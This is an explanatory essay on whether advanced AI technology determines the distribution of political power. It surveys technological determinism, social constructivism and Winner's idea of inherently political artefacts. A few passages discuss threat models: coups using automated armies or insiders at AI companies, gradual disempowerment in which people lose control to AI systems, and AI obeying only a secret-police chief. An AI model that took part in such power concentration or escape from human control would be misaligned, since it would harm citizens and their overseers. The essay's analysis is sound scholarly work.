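# Does the technology of advanced AI determine who holds political power?

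## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops somewhat independently of what anyone wants and shapes society in predictable ways. Social constructivists reply that the choices and conflicts of social groups determine a technology's form and effects. Scholars have argued about this for more than half a century, usually about technologies such as bicycles, weapons and power stations. They now also argue about advanced AI, where the dispute bears directly on who will govern. Some writers hold that AI by its nature concentrates authority or favours autocrats. Others hold that laws, ownership, design and political struggle will decide who gains.

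Suppose two countries receive the same AI systems on the same day. One has contested elections, independent courts and newspapers that criticize ministers. The other has a single party that appoints the judges and owns the newspapers. Both governments can now run a tax office or a police force with far fewer people than before. Twenty years later, must the same kind of people be in charge in both? A strict determinist says yes, because of the AI. A strict constructivist expects the countries to differ for the same reasons they always did, and doubts they will still have the same AI, since whoever is in charge in each will have rebuilt it to suit themselves.

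### Power and architecture

Political power is the capacity to make and enforce decisions that bind other people, or to block them. A parliament that sets a tax has it, and so does a court that strikes the tax down, or a union whose members can stop the trains until a minister gives way. Money and market share don't count by themselves. An AI company with many customers has political power once it can, for example, get a bill withdrawn by threatening to cut off a ministry that cannot work without its software.

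AI's architecture, in the sense that matters for politics, is its technical and industrial make-up: the chips and data centres, the training, the files that hold the finished models, who has access to them, and whose instructions the systems follow. Machine-learning engineers use the word more narrowly, for the layout of a neural network. Most leading models share one layout, the transformer. Replacing it with another design that needed as many chips and as much money would hardly change the political questions.

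### How developers make and run a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To train a model, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data and feed it through the network, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. Much of a model's readiness to follow or refuse an instruction comes from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report. Later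 developers can use a cheaper method called distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and can run the model if they have enough chips. To run a large model, people usually send a request to a data centre, where chips perform a long calculation using the weights and return an answer. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more calculation for each request. The computing capacity used for both training and running models is called compute.

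Developers also decide who gets access to their models, and in what form. Many companies keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Others publish open-weight models for anyone to download, and these can't be recalled. A company can also keep a model for internal use only, in which case outsiders know little about it.

### A notation for the dispute

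Let D stand for the distribution of political power in a country, T for its technology, and I for its institutions, meaning its laws, property rights, parties, courts, and habits of obedience and protest. Each position is a claim about what D depends on.

- Strong determinism: D = f(T). Change the institutions, keep the technology, and the distribution of power ends up the same.
- Strong constructivism: D = g(I), and T = h(I). Institutions settle who holds power, and they also shape the technology.
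- The intermediate view: D = f(T, I). Both matter, and one asks how much D varies across institutions once T is given.

On the constructivist view, T and D will still be correlated, because I causes both. A government that already spies on its citizens will buy more cameras than one that does not. A survey of countries would then find more cameras in the repressive ones even if the cameras had changed nothing, so a correlation between a technology and a type of regime cannot show whether the technology produced the regime.

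Invented numbers make the intermediate view easier to see. A crude measure of D is the percentage of adults whose support a government needs to stay in office. Before AI, the figure is 50 in the first country and 10 in the second. If both figures are 5 twenty years after the same AI arrives, strong determinism looks right. If they are still 50 and 10, the technology has made no visible difference. If they are 30 and 6, power has narrowed in both countries, which points to T, but the first government still needs five times as much support as the second, which points to I. An observer who reported only the fall would seem to disagree with one who reported only the gap, though both would be describing the same two countries.

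Hardly anyone defends pure determinism or pure constructivism, so most of the live disagreement is over how much technology shapes society and how much society shapes technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates a strong determinism, in which technology follows its own internal logic and dictates social change, from a weaker one that admits feedback from society but still gives technical momentum the larger role. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) rejects determinism, which it describes as widespread in computing, where people talk of an AI future as inevitable. It takes the intermediate view that technology and society shape each other. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, recalled in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours being told as a doctoral student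 that determinism was a straw man, a label that critics used and nobody serious accepted.

AI's architecture includes who can use a system and whom it obeys, so T can be defined in a way that assumes the answer. If T includes the fact that every system in the country obeys the president alone, for example, then D follows from T by definition. For a fair test, "the same AI" has to mean the same weights, chips and running costs, with each country free to set whatever it really can set. How much a country can set is a factual question, and a determinist and a constructivist may well disagree about the answer.

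### What evidence could separate the views

The best evidence comes from the same technology under different institutions, but such cases are rarer than they sound. Countries alter the technologies they import, and they differ in wealth, neighbours and much else besides their constitutions, so a comparison of two cases proves little unless one can say what else differed. Simple before-and-after comparisons also have a weakness. As Jedlička brings out, people act on what they expect of a technology, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. If workers or voters organise because they expect AI to displace them, institutions change before the technology arrives, and a study that begins at its arrival will miss that change.

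The timing of adoption is a second kind of evidence. If domestic groups choose their technologies freely, countries with different politics should adopt a new one at quite different times. If they all adopt it as soon as it works, something other than local preference is driving them. *Technological Change and the International System*, which draws on more than 90,000 observations of how fast twenty technologies spread, reports that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power among states was less concentrated. This counts against the view that a technology spreads at its own pace, since the pace varied with relations among states. It also gives little support to the free-choice view, because the paper's explanation is that governments adopt technologies to avoid attack or coercion. This is a form of what may be called competitive selection, in which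 military and economic rivalry pushes societies to adopt what makes rivals stronger. Adoption alone doesn't settle who controls a technology, since two states can build the same telegraph in the same decade and put quite different people in charge of it.

It also matters whether early differences last. Suppose the two countries are as far apart as ever ten years after the same AI arrives, but have converged after fifty. Researchers who stopped at year ten would credit institutions, while those who looked only at year fifty would credit the technology or the rivalry between states. But a lasting gap would not by itself prove free choice. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that large technical systems gather momentum, so people can steer them early on but find them hard to redirect once money, skills and habits are committed. On that account, an early choice could last for generations after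 people lost the ability to change it.

Dafoe thinks the disagreement is largely explained by how long a period and how broad a range of cases researchers study. Those who study a technology close up, through interviews and records of particular decisions, tend to be constructivists, while those who study centuries tend to be closer to determinism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe compares them to people studying water. Some explain waves by wind, others by thrown stones, and a third observer notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first two would be wrong to dismiss the third for lacking a mechanism, though the third should still provide one. The comparison is a fair warning about method, but it does not show that technology shapes political power over the long run. A pattern across centuries may also arise by chance from which societies survived to be counted.

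There is no long-run evidence on AI yet, because chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022 and institutions take decades to change. Evidence on whether differences last has to come from older technologies, and AI may be unlike them.

### Four outcomes under one name

"AI will concentrate power" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the rest.

It can be a claim that some states gain the ability to coerce others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the concentration of power both between and within countries, and raises the possibility that a country at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Here D describes the shares of power held by whole states. It implies nothing about who rules inside the dominant state, since a democracy could come to dominate its rivals and remain a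 democracy.

The claim that AI determines who holds political power can be a claim about firms. According to Jedlička, a few large American corporations, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, control leading AI research, with support from banks, research organisations and government agencies. Which of these companies prospers is mostly a commercial question, but it becomes political when a firm can impose binding decisions on others or block a government's decisions. A government may respond by regulating the firm or taking it over.

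Another claim concerns the power of rulers over citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that such practices are spreading in liberal democracies too, including the United States. A coup is a graver possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says automated armies could make one more likely, whether the plotters are foreign enemies, insiders at the companies that build the systems, or leaders already in office who want to escape the limits on their power. A national lead in AI would not protect citizens against their own leaders, and might help those leaders seize power.

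Finally, people may lose power to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe a well-known scenario called gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over more and more of the work of the economy, culture and the state, without any revolt by machines. Eventually institutions no longer serve human interests, and people can no longer regain control of them. Jedlička objects that nearly every feedback in this scenario makes matters worse and hardly anyone resists. In the notation, T weakens I, and I never counteracts T. This objection concerns how complete the scenario is and leaves open whether resistance would succeed.

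People confuse the last two most often because ordinary citizens lose in both, but they call for different remedies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can change relations of power among people without acting independently, including when it behaves exactly as its operators intend. Making a system perfectly obedient addresses the danger that it will pursue its own ends, but this doesn't help the citizens of a country where the system obeys only the head of the secret police.

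## Can a technology require a particular form of authority?

The AI that obeys only the head of the secret police could presumably have been built to obey a judge as well. Some technologies may not allow even that much choice. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that machines themselves deserve attention, disagreeing both with determinists and with scholars who look past the machine to the social forces behind it. In many cases, he argued, the choice of design settles a dispute in a community, and another design would have settled it differently. But he considered some technologies "inherently political", meaning that they require a particular arrangement of authority or are strongly compatible with one.

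### Designs that settle a dispute

Winner's best-known example is the parkways of Long Island, which lead from New York City towards the ocean beaches. About two hundred overpasses cross them, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who shaped New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s, chose the height to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Poor and black New Yorkers mostly used public transport, so the low bridges reserved the parkways, and Moses's beach park at the end of them, for white people with cars. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

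Another example is Cyrus McCormick II's reaping machine factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, McCormick was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders, and he spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry that unskilled workers could run. The machines were a bad investment financially, since they made worse castings at a higher cost than the old method. McCormick gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

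A technology can have political effects that nobody intended. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts tomato plants, shakes the fruit loose and sorts it, and plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive the handling. A harvester cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though those 600 produced more tomatoes. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Researchers, big growers and manufacturers had each followed their own interests for decades, and most of the gains went to people who already had an advantage, but Winner found no plot among them.

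A community can decide whether to adopt a machine and, if so, what features it should have. A smaller, cheaper harvester, had anyone built one, might have left more growers in business. Like Hughes, Winner thought this freedom largely disappears after the early choices.

### The trouble with the bridges

The evidence for the bridge story is thin. The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in Caro's book. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro that Moses had ordered him to build the bridges low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, noticed the bridges decades after they were built, measured one at eleven feet and inferred the motive himself. Joerges could find no earlier source. He also doubted that the bridges kept anyone from the beach, since a railway had served Long Island since 1877 and ordinary roads ran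 alongside and across the parkways. Moses did veto a railway branch to the beach itself. Caro attributed this to prejudice, but Joerges thought other explanations were possible. Almost every American parkway also banned buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have allowed buses even if he had wanted them.

Later measurements supported Caro's claim that the bridges were unusually low. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared twenty bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the time and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. Eastbound, Moses's bridges averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four were below eight feet, as NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports. Campanella also pointed out that the early parkways excluded buses for the sake of appearance,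 for reasons unrelated to race. The claim about Moses's motive rests mainly on Shapiro's word, and the bridges can't have made much difference to who reached the beach while the ban on buses was in force. They could still have made the ban harder to undo, because a legislature can repeal a rule quickly, but raising two hundred overpasses takes years and a great deal of money.

In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges said that his own version of the story was contestable too, and that he doubted Winner's claim for any technical object, not only Moses's bridges. He argued that the power lies in control rights, meaning who may legitimately use a thing and who may keep others out, and only rarely in its physical form. This fits the parkways rather well, since the ban did more than the low bridges to keep buses off them, but it fits McCormick's foundry badly. McCormick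 owned the factory and had every right to run it before the moulding machines arrived, yet ownership had not been enough to break the union. He needed the machines to make castings without skilled moulders. Winner's point about flexible technologies therefore survives the loss of its most famous example, though textbooks might do better to begin with the foundry.

### Required or merely compatible, inside or outside

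Winner draws two distinctions in his account of inherently political technologies. A technology may strictly require certain social relations or only be strongly compatible with them. Those relations may be internal, among the people who operate the system, or external, in the society around it. Combining these distinctions gives four possible cases.

| | Among the people who run the system | In the wider society |
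|---|---|---|
| Required | The atom bomb's chain of command; obedience to one captain on a ship in danger; fixed hours in a steam-driven mill or on a railway | The prediction that a plutonium industry would force a state to curb civil liberties |
| Strongly compatible | A hierarchy of salaried managers on a large railway | Solar power and a democratic, egalitarian society |

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, used the examples of a ship, a mill and a railway in *On Authority*, an 1872 polemic against socialists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on one's own, and asked whether it would vanish if workers owned the factories. In a cotton mill, the cotton passes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and one steam engine drives the machines, so everyone must start and stop at the same hours. Someone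 also has to settle questions about materials and methods, and each worker has to accept the answer. The same goes for a railway, where trains would collide if people kept their own time. Engels concluded that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing the industry itself.

Engels's argument establishes less than its tone suggests. He allowed that an elected delegate or a majority vote could settle the mill's questions, and that a committee carrying out the majority's decisions could run the railway. He insisted on obedience to a single person only on the ship in danger. The same steam engine can drive a mill where the spinners hold power together by voting or one where the owner holds it. The engine requires individuals to follow a common timetable but does not determine who sets it. The historian Alfred Chandler's claim that large railways needed a hierarchy of managers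 goes further than Engels did, and belongs in the top row only if no other organisation could have run the trains.

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest case of a strict requirement. He argued that because it is so lethal, a state that has one must keep it under a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to anything that might make its workings unpredictable. This applies to democracies as much as dictatorships. But a country can have the bomb without becoming a dictatorship, as the United States, Britain and France have shown by holding contested elections for decades after acquiring it.

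Recycling plutonium might require more authority over people outside the nuclear industry as well as within it. Winner drew on a legal study by Russell Ayres of what would happen if the industry recycled plutonium routinely. Because thieves could make a bomb from it, Ayres expected growing pressure to weaken the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Once someone had stolen some, he thought the case for searching the whole country to find it would be overwhelming. In this scenario, ordinary citizens lose protection against searches and surveillance because of a danger in an industry where most of them do not work.

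Advocates of solar power in the 1970s said that it suited a democratic and egalitarian society better than coal, oil or nuclear power, since people could build it in small units and manage it locally, but they did not say that it required democracy. Winner was cautious even about the claim that it suited democracy. He expected the social results to depend on the particular equipment and on the institutions people created to supply the energy.

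### How authority might spill over

The boundary between inside and outside matters because people commonly rely on it. Winner observed that many Americans accept that democracy stops at the factory gate because they assume that what happens inside a company has little to do with how the country governs itself. He doubted that the two can be separated so easily. He wrote that democracies with nuclear weapons have to find ways to stop the habits and structures used to manage the bomb from spreading to the polity as a whole.

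Winner's evidence was a study of American business leaders, who were impatient with the principle of one person, one vote. They asked why democracy should work for a nation if it doesn't work in a firm. Winner admitted that this was far from conclusive. The study reported what executives thought, not whether they had changed a law or weakened a parliament, and people who dislike votes may be more likely to become executives. But he also described a subtler route, in which the need to keep an important system running overrides other moral and political reasons. A citizen who proposes that workers elect their managers, or that a court review the security of a nuclear plant, is told that the system can't be run that way. If the public accepts this reply often enough, authority can spread without anyone proving that the technology requires it.

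### Who decides what is necessary?

Winner compared a technology's need for certain social conditions to a car's need for wheels. As Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) point out in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, he meant practical necessity and explicitly ruled out logical necessity. Putting a bomb under the control of a town meeting would be a very bad idea, but it involves no logical contradiction.

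Whether a technology requires a form of authority in practice depends on what people want and what they will put up with. Engels's mill needs common working hours to spin cotton in quantity, but someone content with less cotton could go back to the spinning wheel, an option he mentioned with some scorn. The nuclear bomb needs its chain of command only as long as the bomb exists, and most countries have no bomb. Whether a country can safely go without one depends on its rivals, which makes this more a matter of competition between states than of the bomb's own properties. A claim that a technology requires hierarchy is therefore incomplete without the standard of performance, the acceptable risk and the alternatives considered.

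The people who supply these missing parts are often those who already run the system. They know it best, but they also have an interest in the answer. A manager who says that a plant needs managers may be right, but outsiders have reason to ask for evidence. Even a hundred mills run by their owners would not prove that mills require an owner's command, so the most useful evidence is a counterexample, such as a well-run mill with elected supervisors. Winner mentioned that people had offered car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as counterexamples, but he left the matter unsettled.

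A scale with only two steps, "required" and "compatible", may also be too coarse. Longo and Coeckelbergh describe how Jenny Davis extended Winner's approach with a list of verbs. In her account, an object can demand, request, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse a course of action, and can do so differently for different people. A low bridge, for example, allows cars and refuses buses. These verbs describe most machines better than the two-step scale does, although they apply more directly to what individuals can do with an object than to who rules.

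A single exception can't refute the weaker label. The claim that coal is "strongly compatible" with democracy is about a pattern, so testing it means looking at many cases. *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026), an essay from the Dutch technology-ethics centre 4TU.Ethics, does this for energy. It begins with the political theorist Timothy Mitchell's argument that coal helped to produce mass democracy. Early industrial economies depended almost wholly on coal, so miners, railway workers and dockers who struck together could paralyse a country, and they used this to win votes for men, legal unions and the eight-hour day. Oil weakened their power. British miners' strikes in 1972 and 1974 helped to bring down a government, but by 1984 Margaret Thatcher's government had enough oil, nuclear power and stockpiled coal to defeat the miners.

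The same essay also discusses East Asia, where Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China industrialised on coal without producing democracy by Mitchell's route. The historian Victor Seow studied Fushun, a Chinese coal city controlled in turn by a Japanese colonial administration, the Nationalists and the Communists. All three regimes ran it technocratically, in the service of the state, and were interested in labour-saving machines. Coal gave workers leverage in countries where they could organise and use it. China, a one-party state, now has one of the world's leading solar industries. The advocates of solar power in the 1970s were not entirely wrong, because people with rooftop panels may depend less on a utility, but that independence falls far short of democracy.

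### Mumford's two traditions

Lewis Mumford addressed an earlier form of Winner's question in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964). He argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age in the Near East. Democratic technics is small-scale production actively directed by a craftsman or farmer, and is weak but durable. Authoritarian technics is system-centred, immensely powerful and unstable. It began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies. Mumford called these human machines, built of standard, replaceable parts, and said they predated the wheel.

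The human parts of the early systems could disobey. Mumford thought that automation had removed this weakness, and he counted the inventors of computers, nuclear bombs and space rockets among the pyramid builders of his age. In his view, the modern system had no visible king, and even its managers and scientists were caught in it. Most people accept it because of what he called a "magnificent bribe". The system offers everyone food, transport, medicine and entertainment in quantities that once only a few enjoyed, provided they want only what it supplies and take all of it.

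This is a shrewd account of why people put up with large organisations, but it is less helpful on whether a technology can require authority. Mumford defined democratic technics partly by who directs the work, so its link with self-direction is true by definition. His history also counts against determinism, since the Egyptian work army came before the machinery that is supposed to explain such discipline. He traced the danger to democracy to much older human compulsions rather than to any particular discovery or invention. Winner's grid is based on what a given system needs in order to work, and from whom, which is easier to check.

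### Is AI more like a road or a reactor?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, the philosopher Mathias Risse applies Winner's distinction to AI and groups it with roads rather than nuclear power. Planners can lay out a road network so that nearly everyone can get to work, or so that some neighbourhoods stay cut off, whereas nuclear power needs scientific, industrial and military elites to provide and protect it. Risse thinks AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but that the two are not "natural allies" and that bringing them together takes deliberate design and political will. He contrasts China, which uses AI to watch its citizens, with democracies that use digital tools to consult theirs, as Taiwan did when officials, citizens and companies such as Uber negotiated new rules.

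Such contrasts are good evidence that AI does not require autocracy in the wider society. They are weaker evidence about the organisations that make and run AI. A town council that consults residents through a chatbot may govern democratically, while the town has no vote in the company that decides how the chatbot behaves.

Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, start from this dependence but reach the opposite classification. They argue that AI in government is inherently political because it needs data, expertise and infrastructure, which require a new form of governance and encourage partnerships with private companies. They worry that these partnerships strengthen the private sector and entrench existing inequalities. The governance they describe is "horizontally-orientated", with no commander at the top, so a technology can be inherently political without being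 authoritarian. Much of their disagreement with Risse disappears when their claims are placed on the grid. The need for data and expertise is internal and may well be strict. The tendency to partner with private companies looks like strong compatibility, since a government with enough money and staff could build more of the system itself.

Radio imposed a technical constraint but still left societies a choice. Zuckerman (2025), in *AIxDemocracy*, suspects that current AI concentrates power because it needs vast data and huge numbers of machines, but resists calling this inevitable. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used radio for propaganda, while Britain created a public broadcaster that supported local languages and gave political debate a common set of facts. Societies had about ten years to choose before the basic models for radio became fixed. Yet in all these countries, as Zuckerman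 also notes, radio let a very few voices reach a mass audience. The countries differed in who picked those voices. If AI resembles radio, it should concentrate influence in a few people everywhere, but who those people are should vary greatly between countries.

For AI to earn the label that Winner gave the bomb, several further claims would have to be true. One is that nobody can build or run advanced AI except under a small command. High cost does not establish this, because a parliament, a cooperative or a group of universities can own an expensive data centre, just as Engels's spinners could choose a delegate to direct their work. Delegates, committees and votes would have to be unable to do the job, for instance because decisions must be made too quickly for them or because the danger calls for a closed chain of command like the bomb's. The claim would also have to hold for AI in general,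 and "AI" may be too broad a category for that. Hospital scanners and warheads both depend on nuclear physics, but only the warheads need a chain of command. A spam filter and a system that directs armed drones may differ as much. Also, once a developer has published an open-weight model, no chain of command covers the copies.

Even if AI strictly required a particular form of authority inside companies or ministries, that would not determine who governs the country. For that, the people in command of the AI would also have to be beyond the reach of courts and voters, whatever the constitution said. Nuclear weapons never had this effect in the United States, where presidents with the authority to launch them have lost elections and handed that authority to their successors. But a bomb cannot collect taxes, guard a palace or run a ministry, so a president who has one still needs the cooperation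 of many people who might refuse. AI that could do those people's work would remove this dependence, which Mumford saw as the weakness of the old human machines, and the comparison with the bomb would then understate the danger.

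## How much do social groups shape the technologies they use?

Winner usually started with a machine already in use and asked how it affected people or what it required of them. Constructivists start earlier, when several designs are still competing. If they are right, some of what a finished machine seems to require is the result of who won an earlier dispute over its design.

### How the bicycle got its shape

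*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) applies a method from the sociology of science to technology. Sociologists of science had begun to explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, without treating a belief's truth as the reason people came to hold it. Pinch and Bijker proposed to explain successful and failed machines in the same way too. They argued that saying a design worked better does not explain why it won, because people first have to settle what counts as working.

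The researcher first identifies the relevant social groups, each made up of people who share a view of what the object is, whether or not they belong to an organisation. In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. The relevant groups included its makers and the athletic young men who rode it, but also women, whom convention kept off it, and people who hated bicycles. In 1885 a magazine advised a young woman that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. One cycling clergyman complained of villagers who threw stones and thrust sticks into the wheels.

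Pinch and Bijker next show interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups saw different objects and therefore different problems. Young men saw the high-wheeler as fast and found its danger part of the appeal, while women and older men saw it as unsafe. Each problem had several possible solutions, so designs multiplied. The Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879 were attempts at a safer high-wheeler. Lawson's Bicyclette, with a chain driving the rear wheel, looks in hindsight like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while some of the supposed dead ends went into commercial production. Pinch and Bijker argue that the path from the penny-farthing to the modern bicycle looks straight only to historians who already know the outcome.

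Finally, the researcher explains closure, the process by which the dispute ends and one design becomes "the bicycle". Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe two mechanisms. In rhetorical closure, someone declares the problem solved, as when advertisers assured buyers that a bicycle was now safe. In closure by redefinition, a design wins because people come to see it as the answer to a different problem. The standard example, summarised in the lecture notes *The Social Construction*, is the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and racing cyclists did not mind vibration. The tyre won these groups over when it turned out to be faster.

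The tyre also shows a limit of the method, because cyclists' decision that speed mattered did not determine which tyre was faster. A constructivist can rightly answer that a race is itself an agreed test, but agreeing on a test doesn't let anyone choose its result. The bicycle case is good evidence that groups choose among the designs physics allows, and that the range of these designs can be wider than it looks afterwards. It is a poor guide to political power, because owning a bicycle doesn't give anyone command over other people.

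### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Factory machinery bears more directly on who commands. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate these tools. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then followed the tape to make copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned a drawing of the part into numerical instructions, and the machinist on the shop floor mainly watched the machine carry them out.

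Record-playback and numerical control, two ways of automating machine tools, both saved labour. Record-playback still depended on the machinist's skill for every new part, while numerical control shifted that work to programmers in an office closer to management. The US Air Force paid for the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949, and later bought the machines for its contractors. Record-playback fell out of use, and the historian David Noble argued that it never had a fair trial, partly because managers liked the idea of taking control of the pace of work away from unionised machinists.

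The choice also had a technical reason. Record-playback can copy only what a person can do by hand, and some of the aircraft parts the Air Force wanted were too complex for that. Noble accepted this but thought it could not explain why factories with simpler work made the same choice. We can't know how the two methods would have compared with equal funding in the 1950s, so how much the managers' motives mattered remains uncertain.

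The winning design also gave managers less control than they hoped. Tools wore down, programs contained mistakes, and a machine without a skilled attendant could ruin an expensive part. At Kongsberg, a state-owned arms factory in Norway with a strong union, machinists edited the programs themselves. Numerical control made it easier to shift authority to the office, but the union's strength affected how far it shifted. This case fits the intermediate view, D = f(T, I), better than it fits either extreme.

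### Groups with no voice

Winner's 1993 essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* attacked the constructivists for studying the groups that took part in a dispute and overlooking people who never got a hearing. It also criticized them for explaining where technologies came from but saying little about how they affected people afterwards. His own example of the tomato harvester illustrates both complaints. A researcher could have interviewed every engineer, plant breeder and large grower involved, and written a full account of closure, without meeting any of the pickers who lost their jobs.

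Winner also thought that researchers whose method barred them from saying whose interpretation was correct could not judge the result. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replies that he misunderstood the kind of relativism involved. The constructivists have the stronger argument here. A historian can decline to assume that the harvester succeeded because it was the best machine, and still conclude that it did harm.

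Identifying the groups that a study has missed is harder. Pinch and Bijker included women and anti-cyclists, who had no hand in designing bicycles, but both groups had left evidence in the form of letters, magazines and broken spokes. Bijker later proposed asking a few participants which groups mattered, then asking those groups the same question, and so on. Klein and Kleinman point out that this procedure still misses anyone whom all the participants overlook. The result also depends on how long the researcher keeps asking. The 1984 study focused mainly on two groups of potential customers, whereas Bijker's 1995 account gave manufacturers a larger part and added Parliament and advertising.

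Klein and Kleinman's most damaging criticism is that the method doesn't explain why one group's view prevails. Bijker describes closure as consensus, but in the case of fluorescent lighting, which he also studied, a company with patents and the means to defend them had less need to persuade anyone. Bijker later added the idea of a "technological frame", the shared goals, theories and habits that limit what members of a group think possible. Klein and Kleinman welcomed it but found its treatment of power late and vague. They would rather start with the rules that give some groups more resources than others. This part of the theory most needs repair if it is to help explain who will hold power under AI, because a diagram that shows a chip company and a residents' association as equal circles omits the most important difference between them, which is their power.

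### Choice that shrinks with time

Hughes's theory of technological momentum falls between constructivism and determinism, with the balance between them changing as a system grows. In a 1969 article, he traced the history of the German chemical firm BASF. During the First World War, the firm built enormous high-pressure plants to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. After the war, it looked for other uses for the plants and for its engineers' experience with high-pressure hydrogen. It made methanol, then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s, natural oil was cheap and the synthetic petrol could not compete. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, turned to the state, and in December 1933 Hitler's government guaranteed it a price for the petrol.

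The firm's earlier investments gave its managers a strong reason to want a government that would pay for domestically produced fuel, though chemistry did not force them to deal with the Nazis. T = h(I) may be roughly right when a technology is young. Later, T depends more and more on its own earlier state, and institutions start to adjust to it. Hughes drew similar conclusions from comparing the electricity systems of different cities.

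Momentum is easier to recognise afterwards than to measure in advance. If a reform fails, one can say that the system had too much momentum, and if it succeeds, that it had less than people thought. Hughes did not think momentum was permanent. He thought the 1970s oil crisis and environmental laws had helped redirect the American car industry. To make a prediction from the theory, one has to say what a change would cost, who would pay and who could refuse.

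### Who chooses the direction of innovation?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose the direction of innovation, and tend to choose what suits their own interests and vision of progress. Powerful people often prevail by persuading everyone else that their vision serves the common good.

Acemoglu and Johnson spend much of the book arguing against the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They say wages rise only if the technology raises the value of hiring one more worker and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day, and after automation two people do. Output per worker has risen from 10 chairs to 50, but unless the factory can sell more chairs, it has no reason to hire a third worker. In medieval Europe, lords and monasteries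 took most of the gains from better mills. In Britain, ordinary wages did not rise much until decades into industrialisation, when new industries were creating new kinds of work and workers were forming unions and gaining the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI companies now put too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers and too little into tools that would make a nurse or an electrician more capable.

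This supplies the account of power that Klein and Kleinman found missing, and it makes constructivism much less reassuring. If the powerful choose the technology, the current distribution of power shapes AI, which then shapes how power is distributed in the future. Power could become steadily more concentrated even if nothing in the chips or the software required it. A determinist would predict the same outcome, but the remedy would be different, because changing who makes the decisions could still change the technology.

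The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, reviewing the book in *The Wall Street Journal*, objected to its trust in government to steer innovation. The objection has force even for readers who do not share McCloskey's faith in markets, because officials would have to know in advance which inventions will replace workers and which will help them, and often even the inventors do not know. The number of bank tellers in the United States rose for decades after cash machines were introduced, although the machines had seemed certain to replace them. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The book's history also shows plainly that unions and votes changed who received the gains from industry, but it offers less evidence that anyone deliberately steered invention towards machines that were better for workers.

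### Is AI's course already settled?

People who want to steer AI have to deal with the claim that its development can't be steered, and several recent studies examine how people make that claim. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the themes in about fifteen hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. One recurring theme was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, did not think a pause in development would happen and compared the situation to a gold rush.

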